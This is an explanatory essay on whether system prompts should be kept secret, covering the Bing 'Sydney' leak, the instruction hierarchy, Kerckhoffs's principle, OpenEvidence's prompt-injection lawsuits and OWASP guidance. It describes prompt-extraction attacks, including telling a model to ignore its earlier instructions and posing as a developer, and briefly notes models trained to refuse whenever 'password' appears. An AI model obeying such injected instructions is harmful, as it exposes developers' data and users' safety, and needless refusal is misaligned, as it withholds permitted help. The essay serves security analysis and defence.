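# Should System Prompts Be Kept Secret?

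## What a system prompt is and what security through obscurity means

A system prompt is the instructions a developer places in a language model's input before the user's messages. It sets the model's name and manner, the tasks it should help with and the requests it should refuse. Chatbot users normally don't see this text, and many companies prefer to keep it hidden. Whether hiding it makes anyone safer is a version of an older question in cryptography. The question drew wide public attention in February 2023.

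That month Microsoft announced a new Bing search engine, with a chat mode built on OpenAI technology, and opened it to a limited group of testers. A day later Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, obtained the chat mode's instructions. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), he told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write out the text that preceded the conversation, and it did. The text gave the bot the codename Sydney and included a rule against disclosing it. Another line, which the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog that week, described the rules as "confidential and permanent". Marvin von Hagen, also a student, then obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer. Because a model asked for its instructions can make some up, the match was evidence that the list was real. Liu's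 original wording soon stopped working, but he found another that worked. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine.

The lines that circulated dealt with tone, web searches, copyright and offensive jokes. Microsoft had wanted them hidden, though it is not obvious how an attacker could have used them.

### How an application builds the model's input

A language model reads one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. The application assembles that sequence each time a user sends a message. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing sent the model the user's message together with the recent conversation, the top search results, and Microsoft's own instructions, which the company called the "metaprompt".

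Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where her parcel is. The application sends the model a single input containing the shop's instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the conversation so far and the new question. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, and the model then writes a reply to the customer. In both calls, the shop's private instructions are in the same input as the customer's words.

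*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single stream that role tags divide into system, user, assistant and tool text. The tags also encode privilege. System text outranks a user's message, and the model should treat a web page that arrives through a tool as information, not as instructions. But the tags are themselves part of the input. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) calls them conventions rather than an architectural separation, so the model has to learn to respect them.

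The name for what it learns is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI has since added a developer role, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool. They also state the policy exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the role at rank i. Working down from the top:

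Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it is compatible with every instruction ranked above it. Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for a reply in French, the model should answer in French, since it can do so without revealing the PIN, but it should refuse a request for the PIN itself.

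Training makes behaviour that fits that formula more likely, but no component of the model executes it. Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write messages designed to make OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini break the rules, scored its answers with small Python programs, and rewarded the answers that followed the rules. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Such training can also teach a model to refuse whenever the word "password" appears, so the researchers included tasks in which the password was not confidential and a refusal counted as a failure.

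Ordinary training data have a similar effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model nearly always follows the system text in typical training conversations, so a model that learns only the statistics of the data will give that role more weight. The effect is uneven, though, and Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

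An access control, by contrast, is code that checks whether a user may see a record and returns nothing if she may not, however she words the request. The gain Guo and colleagues report is large for a model, but a file server that stopped only 88% of intruders would be considered broken.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker's task need not be harmful. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues give the example of someone persuading a book-summarising bot to write a cheesecake recipe. Injection can be direct, where the attacker types the instructions as a user, or indirect, where the attacker plants them in a web page, document or tool result that the model will read.

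A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its safety rules forbid. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues consider it the broader category, because a user can get forbidden content without impersonating a more privileged role.

Prompt leakage is any disclosure of a system prompt or of information in it. Prompt extraction is the kind of leakage in which someone recovers the prompt by interacting with the application. Liu extracted Bing's prompt by direct injection. This was not a jailbreak, because instructions for the chatbot are not the kind of forbidden content that jailbreaks elicit.

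### What developers put in the prompt

Rickard collected early leaks on his blog and reproduces several prompts from 2022 and 2023. These texts call for some caution because users, rather than the companies, made them public, but they are specific enough to be instructive.

Much of the text in system prompts covers persona and formatting. Snapchat's My AI was told to pretend to be a friend, keep nearly every message to a sentence or two, use emojis sparingly and not tell the user that it was pretending. Perplexity, an AI search service, limited answers to 80 words and specified a citation format. Other instructions cover tools. Bing's chat mode could run up to three searches per turn and could give only links that appeared in the search results. Some instructions are safety rules, such as Snapchat's ban on jokes about race or religion. GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, was told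 to refuse to discuss its own rules, in the same "confidential and permanent" wording as Bing's.

The Snapchat prompt also included the user's town and the local time. Software must have filled these in for each conversation, so a prompt can mix text that is the same for everyone with data about one person.

Business applications add commercial rules to the prompt. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the non-profit software-security body OWASP, describes a hypothetical bank chatbot whose prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. The guidance, which advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret, also gives examples of prompts that contain descriptions of what an administrator may do, or credentials such as passwords, API keys (strings that let one program use another's service) and database connection details. Credentials end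 up in prompts by mistake, when somebody pastes in a login so that the model can reach a database.

The harm from disclosure depends on which of these items is disclosed. Disclosing the persona causes the company some embarrassment. Disclosing the loan limit does little harm if the bank's servers enforce it, but could do a good deal if the bank relies only on the model to follow it. If the database password is disclosed, anyone who can reach the database can use it immediately.

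### A secret mechanism and a secret key

In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. Most are practical, such as that the cipher should suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

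Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army has to issue these to many people, and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle where one of those people takes part. The term did not cover the key, which had to be short enough to memorise and easy to change under his third requirement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

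Kerckhoffs applied this requirement only to systems that serve a whole army for an unlimited time. He thought many ingenious schemes would be good enough for a few people exchanging letters for a short time. A public chatbot is more like the army's system, because many people use it over a long period.

He also rejected the view that a cipher need only hold for the three or four hours in which a battlefield order matters, because some messages matter for longer and an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read the next one in the same key. Leaked prompts are similar in that the first person to extract one can post it for everyone else.

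In 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the principle into a mathematical assumption. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations. The key i selects one of them, Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. He grants that this assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe to design under. He also thinks it is realistic, because an enemy will eventually work out which system is in use.

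He has a second answer to the objection that this assumption is too generous to the enemy. If the enemy does not know which of three types of cipher is in use, the type can count as part of the key. This adds little secrecy, because the enemy has only three types to try instead of one, whereas the key of a simple substitution cipher alone has 26! settings, about 4 × 10²⁶. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can read the message.

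Computer security adopted the idea as "open design", one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the page for a university course. Under this principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

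The opposite practice, security through obscurity, relies on attackers not knowing how a system works to keep it safe. The phrase was in use by the early 1990s. In *saltzer and schroeder on information protection*, a post to the cypherpunks mailing list, peter (1993) applied it to hidden cryptographic algorithms and said that experts dismissed such algorithms.

Not everyone has dismissed secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some people, especially in military security, agree that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance but would still keep its design secret. A secret design may make breaking in harder and, in particular, increase the risk of getting caught.

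Most of a system prompt is mechanism in Kerckhoffs's sense, rather than a key, because it is long, largely the same for every user, and harder for the developer to replace than a password. A credential in the prompt is a key stored with the mechanism, and the remedy is to move the credential out of the prompt.

Safety rules fit the analogy less well. An enemy who knows a cipher's design still needs the key to read the message. An instruction to refuse a certain kind of request may have no equivalent of a key, only the model's trained tendency to follow the instruction. Kerckhoffs's principle is still sound guidance for developers, who should design as if attackers know the prompt, but it can't provide the missing protection.

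### Three questions and three views

People arguing about secret prompts often confuse three questions: whether the company publishes the text, whether it tries to keep the text confidential, and whether anyone's safety depends on the text staying unknown.

The answers to these questions are independent. A company may decline to publish its prompt without trying to stop users from extracting it. It may also guard the prompt closely, perhaps for commercial reasons, and still build the application so that a leak would do no damage. Kerckhoffs's principle permits this. Petitcolas, who put the 1883 article online, notes that the method doesn't have to be public, but its designer must treat it as if it were. A company relies on security through obscurity only if the answer to the question about safety is yes.

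Microsoft tried to keep Bing's metaprompt confidential. It is harder to judge from outside whether Bing's safety depended on that secrecy. Microsoft's April 2023 account describes classifiers and content filters working alongside the metaprompt, so it was not the only safeguard by then.

There are three views on what developers should do with system prompts. One is that they should keep the prompts secret, because the prompts are valuable work and secrecy is an extra obstacle for attackers. Another is that they should assume attackers can read the prompts and design their systems accordingly, whether or not the prompts are published. A third is that they should publish the prompts so that users and outside researchers can see what instructions a model is working under. A developer could combine the second approach with either of the others.

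The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much a company owes its users, but much of it is about facts. People disagree on whether a prompt can stay secret when anyone can question the model that uses it, and on whether reading the prompt measurably helps an attacker. They also disagree on how much of an application's safety a developer can move out of the prompt and into ordinary code, where knowing the rules doesn't help anyone break them.

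## The case for keeping system prompts secret

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers can keep a prompt confidential as long as safety doesn't depend on it. Those who want to do so worry that others will copy the prompt, that attacks will become easier, and that customers will game published rules. These worries apply to different parts of a prompt.

### The prompt as paid work

Many AI products consist of another company's language model and a set of instructions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, argue that the whole "secret sauce" of many of these products is how the company uses the model, since the model itself is probably available to anyone. Somebody who has the prompt can then essentially replicate the product's behaviour. People also buy and sell prompts on sites such as PromptBase.

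A copier also needs to know which model the product runs on, and the prompt helps identify it. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 simulated services by giving ten prompts to each of six models. They ran their reconstruction of each prompt on all six models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They picked the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

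In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about newer products, whose prompts can exceed 4,000 tokens and include tool descriptions, working procedures and safety rules. In their view, someone who copies such a prompt can reproduce a sophisticated service at almost no cost. They judge a copied prompt partly by its "functionality", meaning how closely the answers it produces match the original service's answers to ordinary questions. A copy can score well without matching the original's wording, so a company could lose most of its prompt's commercial value without a verbatim leak.

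OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, has made the commercial argument for secrecy in court. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) calls the system prompt a "crown jewel", the product of years of investment, experiment and insight into competitors. The complaint adds the usual justification for intellectual property, that companies have little reason to pay for trial and error if a rival can take the results.

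The complaint gives only OpenEvidence's side, and it also describes assets that a thief could not get from the prompt: a model trained specifically for medicine, a constant supply of new research and a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A rival with only the prompt would have only part of the product. The risk of copying is therefore the strongest reason for secrecy when a company has added little except instructions to a public model, and it becomes a weaker reason as the company adds its own data, tools and training.

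### Making attackers work where the developer can see them

The security argument is that an attacker who has to discover the rules will spend time on it, make mistakes and leave traces. It doesn't depend on secrecy stopping a determined attacker, as critics sometimes suggest. Saltzer and Schroeder made an early version of this argument when they remarked on an attacker's increased risk of getting caught.

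Suppose an attacker wants a bank's chatbot to approve a transfer that it should refuse. If he has the prompt, he can load it into his own model, rehearse thousands of attacks in private and send the bank only the one that worked. Li and colleagues say the attacker's ultimate goal is to use the copied prompt this way, as a "white-box proxy" for the real service. They measure the prompt's value as adversarial utility, which is how much having it raises the success rate of a later attack. Without the prompt, he has to practise on the bank's own system, where the bank can log his attempts, slow him down or close his account. Any questions he asks about the chatbot's instructions will also stand out, because customers rarely ask about them.

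OpenEvidence's experience shows that this kind of monitoring can work, up to a point. The company alleges that Louis Mullie, co-founder and chief medical officer of the Canadian competitor Pathway Medical, registered an account in September 2024 and tried dozens of times on or around 9 November to get the chatbot to reveal its prompt. OpenEvidence had logged the messages and could connect them to him. It sent Pathway a warning letter on 19 December and began blocking accounts it suspected were Pathway's, but it concedes that it cannot know what other accounts Pathway may have used. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says that Mullie had registered under his real name and email address, so an attacker who tried harder to hide would have been harder to identify.

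In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire offered a general theory of when such secrecy is worthwhile. He wanted to reconcile the cryptographers' rule against security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships. Disclosure can show attackers where a defence is weak, but it can also let defenders find and repair the weakness, so Swire compares the two effects. He expects disclosure to help defenders more in the case of open-source software, and attackers more in the case of a military operation.

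In his account, how much a hidden feature protects depends on how well it works against the first attack, how many attacks there are, how much an attacker learns from each, how easily attackers share what they have learned, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attempt. A covered pit outside a fort may stop the first party of soldiers, but if any of them gets home, the defenders will need a new pit somewhere else to stop the second. Computer systems usually face the same attack many times, so secrecy tends to protect them less than it protects a fort.

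A public chatbot meets most of these conditions poorly. Anyone can question it repeatedly, often from a new account. An attacker can learn a little from each refusal about what the model will resist, and a single success can reveal the entire prompt. Attackers also share what they find. Li and colleagues took some of their test prompts from public collections of leaked ones.

The developer's ability to respond supports secrecy more strongly. A software company has to persuade customers to install a fix, but a chatbot's operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and the new version applies to everyone at once. Rewriting works well for an internal codename or a phrase that an attacker has learned to exploit, but less well for a refund policy, because the new wording must still express the same policy.

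Developers can also limit the number of attempts to extract a prompt. OpenEvidence allowed the general public two questions a week, which made trial and error slow, but let registered health professionals ask as many as they liked. That difference helps to explain why the company cared so much about who had registered and how. Secrecy should last longer still in an internal assistant that only a firm's identified employees can use, because fewer people can try and each of them risks losing their job.

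Swire's comparison also includes how much disclosure helps defenders, which for many prompts may be very little. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (2002), the security writer Bruce Schneier gave two reasons to publish cryptographic designs: a large community is able and willing to examine them, and other people who build such systems can learn from their mistakes. Where neither is true, he saw no benefit in publishing, even if it would do no damage. Outside experts would probably not volunteer to review a furniture shop's delivery instructions, but they might well review the prompt of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. This defence of secrecy therefore applies mainly to small and specialised applications.

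Schneier is generally critical of secrecy. In *Homeland Insecurity*, Charles Mann's 2002 profile of him for *The Atlantic*, he described every secret as a potential point of failure and secrecy as a main cause of brittleness. A brittle system collapses when one part fails, while a well-designed one loses only some of its protection. How well an application withstands a leaked prompt depends, as with the bank's loan limit, on whether anything besides the model enforces the rules. Secrecy is therefore "one layer among several" only if the developer has built the other layers.

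### Rules that people could game

Honest users can learn what to expect from a published rule, but dishonest users can also learn how to stay just inside it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Because the figure is public, people split large deposits into smaller ones, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to do this to avoid a report. The US tax authority, by contrast, does not disclose the formula it uses to score returns for audit.

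A system prompt can contain rules that people could exploit if they knew them. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to approve refunds below $50 without asking for a photograph of the damaged goods. Once customers know the figure, some will falsely claim $49 worth of damage. They can do this without hacking the chatbot or making it break its instructions. Moving the rule from the prompt into ordinary code would not solve the problem, because the code would approve the same false claims.

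This may be the best argument for secrecy, because no access control can replace the secret number. It still depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. If the threshold is a whole number of dollars up to $1,000, someone who gets a yes or no each time can find it in about ten attempts, because each answer can halve the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each attempt requires buying something and making a claim, ten attempts take time and money, and the shop can notice the pattern. But a chatbot that is willing to discuss hypothetical refunds lets someone make all ten for free. A shop that wants to keep its threshold secret therefore has to prevent the model from revealing it through its decisions as well as its words.

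The argument for secrecy applies only to instructions that someone could exploit by complying with them, which plausibly include fraud thresholds and the triggers for a manual review. It doesn't apply to instructions about tone and formatting, which make up much of what has leaked so far.

### What model makers promise developers

A developer who wants to keep a system prompt secret needs a model that won't reveal it, and the companies that train models have written rules about this. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. Under the February 2025 version, a model whose developer has said nothing about confidentiality should use judgement, considering how sensitive the text is and whether the developer would want it revealed. OpenAI gives the example of instructions and function descriptions that show how an app works. The developer probably considers these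 proprietary, so the model should not reveal them. If a user tries to extract them, the model should refuse without confirming or denying what they contain.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may decline to share a system prompt or to name the model a product runs on. But it should not deny being Claude, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Anthropic also asks Claude to meet a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies, so Claude can refuse to repeat its instructions but can't claim that it has none.

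Developers lose little by distinguishing between withholding a system prompt and lying about it. Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so an attacker learns almost nothing from confirmation that one exists. The distinction does rule out some measures that a very secretive developer might like, such as telling the model to present a false prompt as the real one.

Neither company's rules guarantee that a system prompt will stay secret. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that no method of preventing prompt leaks is foolproof. It recommends leak-resistant wording only when absolutely necessary, because the extra complexity can make the model worse at the rest of its task.

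### What makes a prompt a trade secret

If the model reveals the prompt anyway, the developer may still have a legal remedy. American law protects trade secrets without requiring the owner to disclose them publicly. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) lists injunctions and potentially large damages among the other advantages of this protection.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it "through proper means". The owner must then show misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it had come by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent after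 obtaining it in such a way.

Congress defined "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage. It expressly excluded reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by examining it. A drinks company may therefore buy a competitor's cola and analyse it, but may not bribe an employee for the recipe.

OpenEvidence accepts it as normal for a company to ask a rival's chatbot ordinary questions and compare the answers with those of its own product. It likens this to buying a bottle of a competitor's drink and tasting it. It likens prompt injection to sneaking onto the competitor's premises, or posing as a trusted supplier, to get the recipe. The opposing view is that people who extract a prompt don't trespass, because they type questions into a box the company provides for questions, and the company's product answers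 them. Troutman (2025), an American law firm, asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still qualify as a trade secret.

OpenEvidence has a respectable case that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. It says that it encrypts its code, that it trains the model to resist prompt injection, and that its terms of use ban attempts to extract proprietary information. Employees and consultants sign confidentiality agreements, and only the handful of people who work on the prompt can see it. A company would have a much weaker case if any employee could open its prompt and its model had no instructions about confidentiality.

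### The suits against Pathway and Doximity

OpenEvidence sued Pathway and Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025, alleging misappropriation of trade secrets, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie got his account by using a Florida health professional's identification number. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the case perhaps the most closely watched trade-secret suit in Massachusetts that year.

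Pathway Medical responded on 16 June with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a case because the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if its factual allegations were true. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a secret. The complaint described the system prompt with metaphors such as "blueprint" and "brain", and OpenEvidence had not shown the court the text, even under seal. Pathway also argued that because other AI companies, including Anthropic, publish system prompts, OpenEvidence had to explain what was special about its own.

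Pathway also argued that it had taken nothing. The whole episode was one 15-minute chat, and OpenEvidence had quoted Mullie's messages but left out the chatbot's replies. According to Pathway, the replies were variations on a statement that the question was outside the chatbot's scope. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for claims they can't yet support from direct knowledge. Pathway answered that the statute covers acquisition, not attempts. That doesn't defeat everything OpenEvidence wanted, because the statute also lets a court issue an injunction against threatened misappropriation, and OpenEvidence had been careful to allege that Pathway had acquired "or threatened to acquire" its secrets.

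Pathway said of the false registration that Mullie is a licensed Canadian doctor and so has no American identification number to enter. It added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead, who is not a doctor, had registered with Pathway as one.

In its memorandum, Pathway argued against the trade-secret claim on the grounds that the plaintiff had not identified a secret or alleged that anyone had obtained it. It stressed that the site was public mainly in answer to the computer fraud claim. Some legal commentary attributes a broader argument to the defendants. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* describes the June motion as claiming that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* describes a defence that the prompt was no secret because any member of the public could ask the assistant for it.

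The judge never had to choose between these positions because, Steptoe reports, OpenEvidence responded to the motion with an amended complaint that dropped the trade-secret and copyright claims and kept the breach-of-contract claim. This is consistent with JD Supra's report that the company filed an amended complaint in the Pathway case on 21 August 2025. Steptoe regrets the decision to drop the claims because it left open whether prompt injection is an improper means.

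On 20 June OpenEvidence had also sued Doximity, a larger American company that runs a network for doctors. It alleged that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors to manipulate the chatbot, according to *legal.io*'s *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*. In August Doximity announced its purchase of Pathway, which OpenEvidence was also suing. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit on 23 October without prejudice, meaning that it could bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that it intended to pursue them in the Doximity case. On 31 October lawyers told the court that a third suit, against Veracity Health in California, had been settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

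That left Doximity, which asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025 and accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition. By November, the defendants were also alleging a smear campaign, according to the filings listed on Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The parties were still fighting over discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, when they told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had settled in principle. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) names Pathway as a party to the agreement. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported the settlement five days later. None of the three suits will therefore produce a final judgment on whether a company can own a secret that its chatbot might reveal to outsiders.

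### Can an extractable prompt remain a trade secret?

The best reason to think that an easily extracted prompt can still be a trade secret is that the statute requires reasonable measures to protect it, not perfect ones. The information must also not be readily ascertainable through *proper* means, so if prompt injection is improper, the ease of extracting a prompt that way doesn't disqualify it.

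An appeals court has ruled that information is not always free to take just because a public website gives it out. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to collect millions of life-insurance quotes. The court held that taking so many by bot could be improper, even though any visitor could look up a quote. The ruling helps prompt owners, but the comparison is imperfect because the court was concerned with the scale of the copying and the database behind the quotes, whereas one successful message may be enough to obtain a system prompt.

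However, the exclusion for reverse engineering has no exception for conversational products. Someone who extracts a prompt uses the public interface like any other user, sending text and studying the replies. The owner also knows the risk. OpenEvidence itself explains that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they have to respond to whatever input they receive, and it dates public reports of the problem to 2022. A judge could fairly ask whether a company takes reasonable measures to protect its most valuable text when it puts that text into every conversation the model has with the public.

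The way someone gains access to the system may matter more than the message they use to extract the prompt. Trade secret law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a competitor who uses a real doctor's credentials to get unlimited access is in a worse legal position than a member of the public who sends the same message to the free version. The terms of use could also matter if the user agreed to them. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms did not bind visitors who had never clicked to accept them, while OpenEvidence said that registered users had expressly agreed. An advantage of suing for breach of contract is that the company doesn't need to prove that the prompt was a secret.

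Owners also have difficulty proving both that a prompt was well protected and that someone acquired it. If the model refuses every request, as Pathway says OpenEvidence's did, the prompt looks well protected, but the owner has no acquisition to sue over. If the model recites the prompt, the owner can point to an acquisition, but the defendant will cite the recital as evidence that the text was never well protected. An owner can answer that argument by showing that it took serious precautions and that the attacker was unusually determined or deceptive, which is roughly what OpenEvidence set out to do.

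Even a clear legal victory would protect owners mainly against competitors. A rival company is easy to identify, and a court can order it to withdraw its product. Someone who posts a prompt online may be anonymous, and once enough people have read the text, it becomes generally known and stops being a trade secret, even if a court rules against the person who posted it. A lawsuit therefore does little for a developer trying to protect a shop's refund threshold, because people can keep exploiting the figure until the shop changes the rule.

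## The case for assuming attackers can read them

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by assuming from the start that the prompt will leak. She may still leave it unpublished, tell the model not to repeat it and sue a competitor who takes it. But she can't let anyone's money, data or safety depend on the text staying secret.

Assuming that attackers can read a system prompt is a design rule, not a forecast. The prompt for a firm's internal assistant might stay private for years. Its developer should still make Shannon's pessimistic assumption, because the application will then be safe whether or not attackers read the prompt.

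This approach is less useful to a company whose product is little more than its prompt. The company can protect its customers from the effects of a leak, but competitors would still get the product.

### OWASP's argument

The best-known statement of this view is the entry on system prompt leakage in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP tells developers not to consider the prompt a secret and not to use it as a security control. A developer who pastes a database password into the prompt is treating it as a secret. She is using it as a security control if its instruction that only administrators may change user records is the only thing preventing other people from changing them.

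OWASP then argues that disclosure is not the real fault in either case. The password was stored where the model could read it. The rule about administrators left the model to decide who counts as one, which is a job for the code that manages logins and permissions. Both faults would exist even if nobody could extract the prompt. A customer who has never seen the rule about administrators might still talk the model into changing a record.

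OWASP also thinks that hiding the exact wording achieves little, because people who use the application infer the instructions from what the model refuses and how it formats its answers. If a chatbot gives the same refusal whenever someone asks about another customer, a user will work out the rule after a few tries.

OWASP gives no measurements for this, and claims only that attackers will almost certainly discover "many" of the rules. That is plausible for rules about formatting and common refusals, which show up in ordinary conversations. A rule that applies only in rare cases, such as a trigger for a manual fraud review, could stay hidden much longer. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, offers some support from research on more than 170 real assistants. He reports that an assistant may resist a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal its tools,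 its limits and where it gets its knowledge. He doesn't say what share of them did so, and his employer, Akamai, is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing.

The 2025 entry isn't entirely consistent. In its examples, OWASP says a bank's internal rules "should be kept confidential" and warns that attackers who learn the daily transaction limit can get around it. They could do so only if the bank's servers didn't enforce the limit, which is the fault OWASP has already identified. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a bank may keep such rules confidential but must not rely on their secrecy.

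### The 2026 revision

On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list, which renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved it from seventh place to eighth. According to a summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the category now covers everything an application puts in the model's input without showing the user, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. OWASP kept its central advice: "Practitioners should design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". The drop of one place doesn't mean much, since three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and the rest from recorded incidents.

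The wider scope makes sense because tool descriptions can be more useful to an attacker than a persona. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the developer training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker who extracts the names and parameters of an application's tools. The attacker has no password and hasn't broken any rule, but now knows which tools to target.

Invicti reports that OWASP now treats exposure of the system prompt as an amplifier of other risks. This concedes more to advocates of secrecy than the 2025 edition, which said that disclosure "does not present the real risk". But exposure can only amplify a risk that already exists. If a refund tool itself checks whether the customer is owed money, an attacker gains little from knowing the tool's name.

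Security researchers still report leaked prompts as vulnerabilities. One example is OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an advisory about a program for running chatbots that sent ordinary users the prompts administrators had written. The advisory has a severity score of 6.5 (medium) and cites OWASP's 2025 entry. That citation is a little odd, given what OWASP argued there, but the program failed to enforce a permission when it showed users a setting that belonged to administrators, which is a fault whatever the prompts contain.

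### The comparison with code in a browser

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Willison compares system prompts to client-side HTML and JavaScript, the code a website sends to a visitor's browser. Developers can obfuscate this code to make it hard to read, but they should expect that people can view it if they try hard enough. Willison made the comparison after researchers showed that they could reconstruct prompts from a model's answers to normal questions, and he concluded that protecting prompts isn't worth the effort.

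A system prompt can tell the model a shop's refund rules so that customers get correct answers, while the shop's server decides whether to issue a refund. Web developers have long divided checks between the browser and the server in a similar way. A page may warn a shopper that her discount code has expired, which saves her time, but the server must check the code again when she pays because she can alter the page on her own computer.

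The comparison is imperfect because a browser receives an exact copy of the page's code, whereas a chatbot's users receive only its replies. They have to extract or reconstruct the prompt, and may not know whether they got it right. Willison's comparison therefore doesn't fully support his conclusion. Many companies obfuscate their JavaScript because it takes little effort, and a developer could hide her prompt for the same reason.

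### Official guidance

The American standards agency NIST (2025) accepts in its guide to attacks on AI systems that prompts can be "commercial secrets", since a good one may draw on considerable expertise. But it warns that defences against prompt theft "have yet to be proven rigorous", and suggests that developers design on the assumption that a model may leak sensitive data it can access. This assumption has to cover more than the developer's instructions, because the techniques that extract a system prompt can also extract database rows or the text of a PDF from the model's input.

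The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He doesn't discuss whether to hide prompts, but his account of language models gives developers little reason to rely on secrecy. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the user's text as a command. He argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

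He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges. He recommends using safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

NIST and David C both assume that attackers can sometimes make the model disobey the system prompt, which is a stronger assumption than that attackers can read it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 edition also advises developers to expect that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions.

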